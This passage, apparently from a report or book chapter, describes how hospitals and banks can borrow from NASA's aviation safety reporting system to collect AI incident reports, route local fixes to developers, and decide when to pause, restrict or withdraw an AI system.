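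The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects and passes on safety warnings from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers. NASA has run it for the FAA since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. This protection does not cover deliberate violations or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

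Experienced aviation staff, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports. They may phone the reporter for details before removing the names. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. NASA can't order changes. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to report.

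### Reporting in hospitals and banks

When a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules do not cover advice software that the law does not class as a device. Staff can also report errors through patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law keeps those reports out of most lawsuits.

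AI incidents are hard to recognise. If a doctor accepts bad advice from an AI system, the hospital may record a diagnostic error without mentioning the software. In 2024, Handley and colleagues read 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and could not tell in another 148 because the reports contained too little information.

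Banks, by contrast, mostly report cyberattacks and system outages. Since 2022, American banks have had to tell their regulator about serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours, and EU banks have had a similar duty for major computer incidents since January 2025. Under either rule, a bank would probably not have to report a credit model that keeps running but wrongly refuses 60 people. The bank might learn of the refusals from complaints, but other banks that buy the same faulty data might never hear about them, partly because dealings between banks and their supervisors are largely confidential.

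Patient safety organisations come closest to NASA's role, but neither health care nor finance has a comparable national system for AI. Staff may also get little help from their employers. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, who reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors when they used AI. Raz and colleagues propose shared registries in which hospitals, suppliers, patient groups and independent auditors compare how systems perform.

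A hospital or bank can copy part of the aviation system without waiting for a registry. It can accept reports of near misses, have someone outside the department remove the names, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. It should tell each reporter what it did in response, or the reports will soon stop.

### Getting local fixes to managers and developers

Staff often solve a problem without reporting it. Raz and colleagues describe physicians who work out for themselves where an AI is good enough and where its "factory settings" produce too many alerts.

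Suppose a sepsis system gives false alarms for patients who have just had surgery, and the nurses on one ward start to dismiss its alerts for those patients. This saves time, but the developer doesn't find out, so other hospitals get the same false alarms. A new nurse sees colleagues dismissing alerts and starts dismissing them for every patient. A manager notices the dismissals and asks the developer to put fuller explanations in the alerts. The alerts now take longer to read, and nurses ignore more of them.

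*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) traces such failures through four stages: dividing the work, using the system, getting feedback and long-term adoption. Unclear roles at the start make people less attentive later and leave them doing unrecorded work to fill the gaps. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Detailed explanations, for example, can overload people and make them more likely to accept whatever the AI recommends. The paper assembles these links from earlier research and does not test a whole chain, but they still give managers good reason to find out why people are behaving as they do before applying a fix.

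Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, proposes "keeping the organization in the loop". He draws on cases of predictive maintenance, where AI helps staff decide when machines need attention. Specialists interpret the output together, change the workflow and refine the rules for improving the system, so that what one person learns changes how everyone works. This takes effort, and Herrmann argues that no single arrangement suits every organisation.

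On the sepsis ward, a nurse would report the false alarms to a named owner, who would collect similar reports and discuss them each week with nurses, IT staff and a manager. They might raise the alert threshold for surgical patients and send the developer some examples. The owner would tell the ward what had changed. A month later, they would check the false alarms again and look for any sepsis cases that the new threshold had missed.

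The owner needs real authority. In a radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers the power to restrict or suspend the AI and demand updates. It also warns that combining incidents into totals can hide clinically important errors, so someone should read the original reports.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), on AI coaching between therapy sessions, suggests that reports are having an effect if reviewers' findings lead to new thresholds and changes in the AI's responses, and if automated and human evaluations increasingly agree. Rising agreement is ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate, since the human reviewers may just be copying the automated score, so they should judge a sample without seeing that score.

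### When to pause or withdraw a system

Pausing a system can lead to more errors. In the earlier example, doctors who had used the AI for six months got 83% of cases right with it and 77% just after losing it. At a hospital with 2,000 cases a month, doctors would make 120 more errors a month during a pause. A pause would do more good than harm only if the suspected fault caused more than 120 extra errors a month, or more serious ones.

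Sometimes it is enough to restrict an AI rather than withdraw it completely. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that support them fail. For example, if nobody is available to check the orders an AI agent places, the agent could go back to suggesting them. If a fault affects one site or group of patients, the hospital can switch the AI off for that site or group and keep using it elsewhere.

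An organisation should pause the whole system if any of the following is true:

- Someone has suffered serious harm, the AI may have contributed, and the same thing could happen again before the investigation ends.
- The model or an important data source has changed and nobody has tested the result.
- The monitoring has stopped working, for example because the logs are incomplete or nobody is doing the second reviews.

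It should withdraw the system if:

- The yearly review finds that the team is no better than people alone, after counting the cost and the time spent checking.
- Two attempts at a fix have failed to bring errors below the agreed limit.
- The supplier refuses to explain a change or correct a known fault.
- Safe use needs more checking than the organisation can staff.

Pausing or withdrawing the AI requires a way to work without it, or with its previous version, that staff have already rehearsed. Before restarting, the organisation should run the corrected system in shadow mode and check a fresh sample of cases. If it withdraws the system for good, it should keep the model version and logs for investigators, and contact anyone the system's errors may have harmed. It should also warn the supplier and other users, whose systems may have the same fault.
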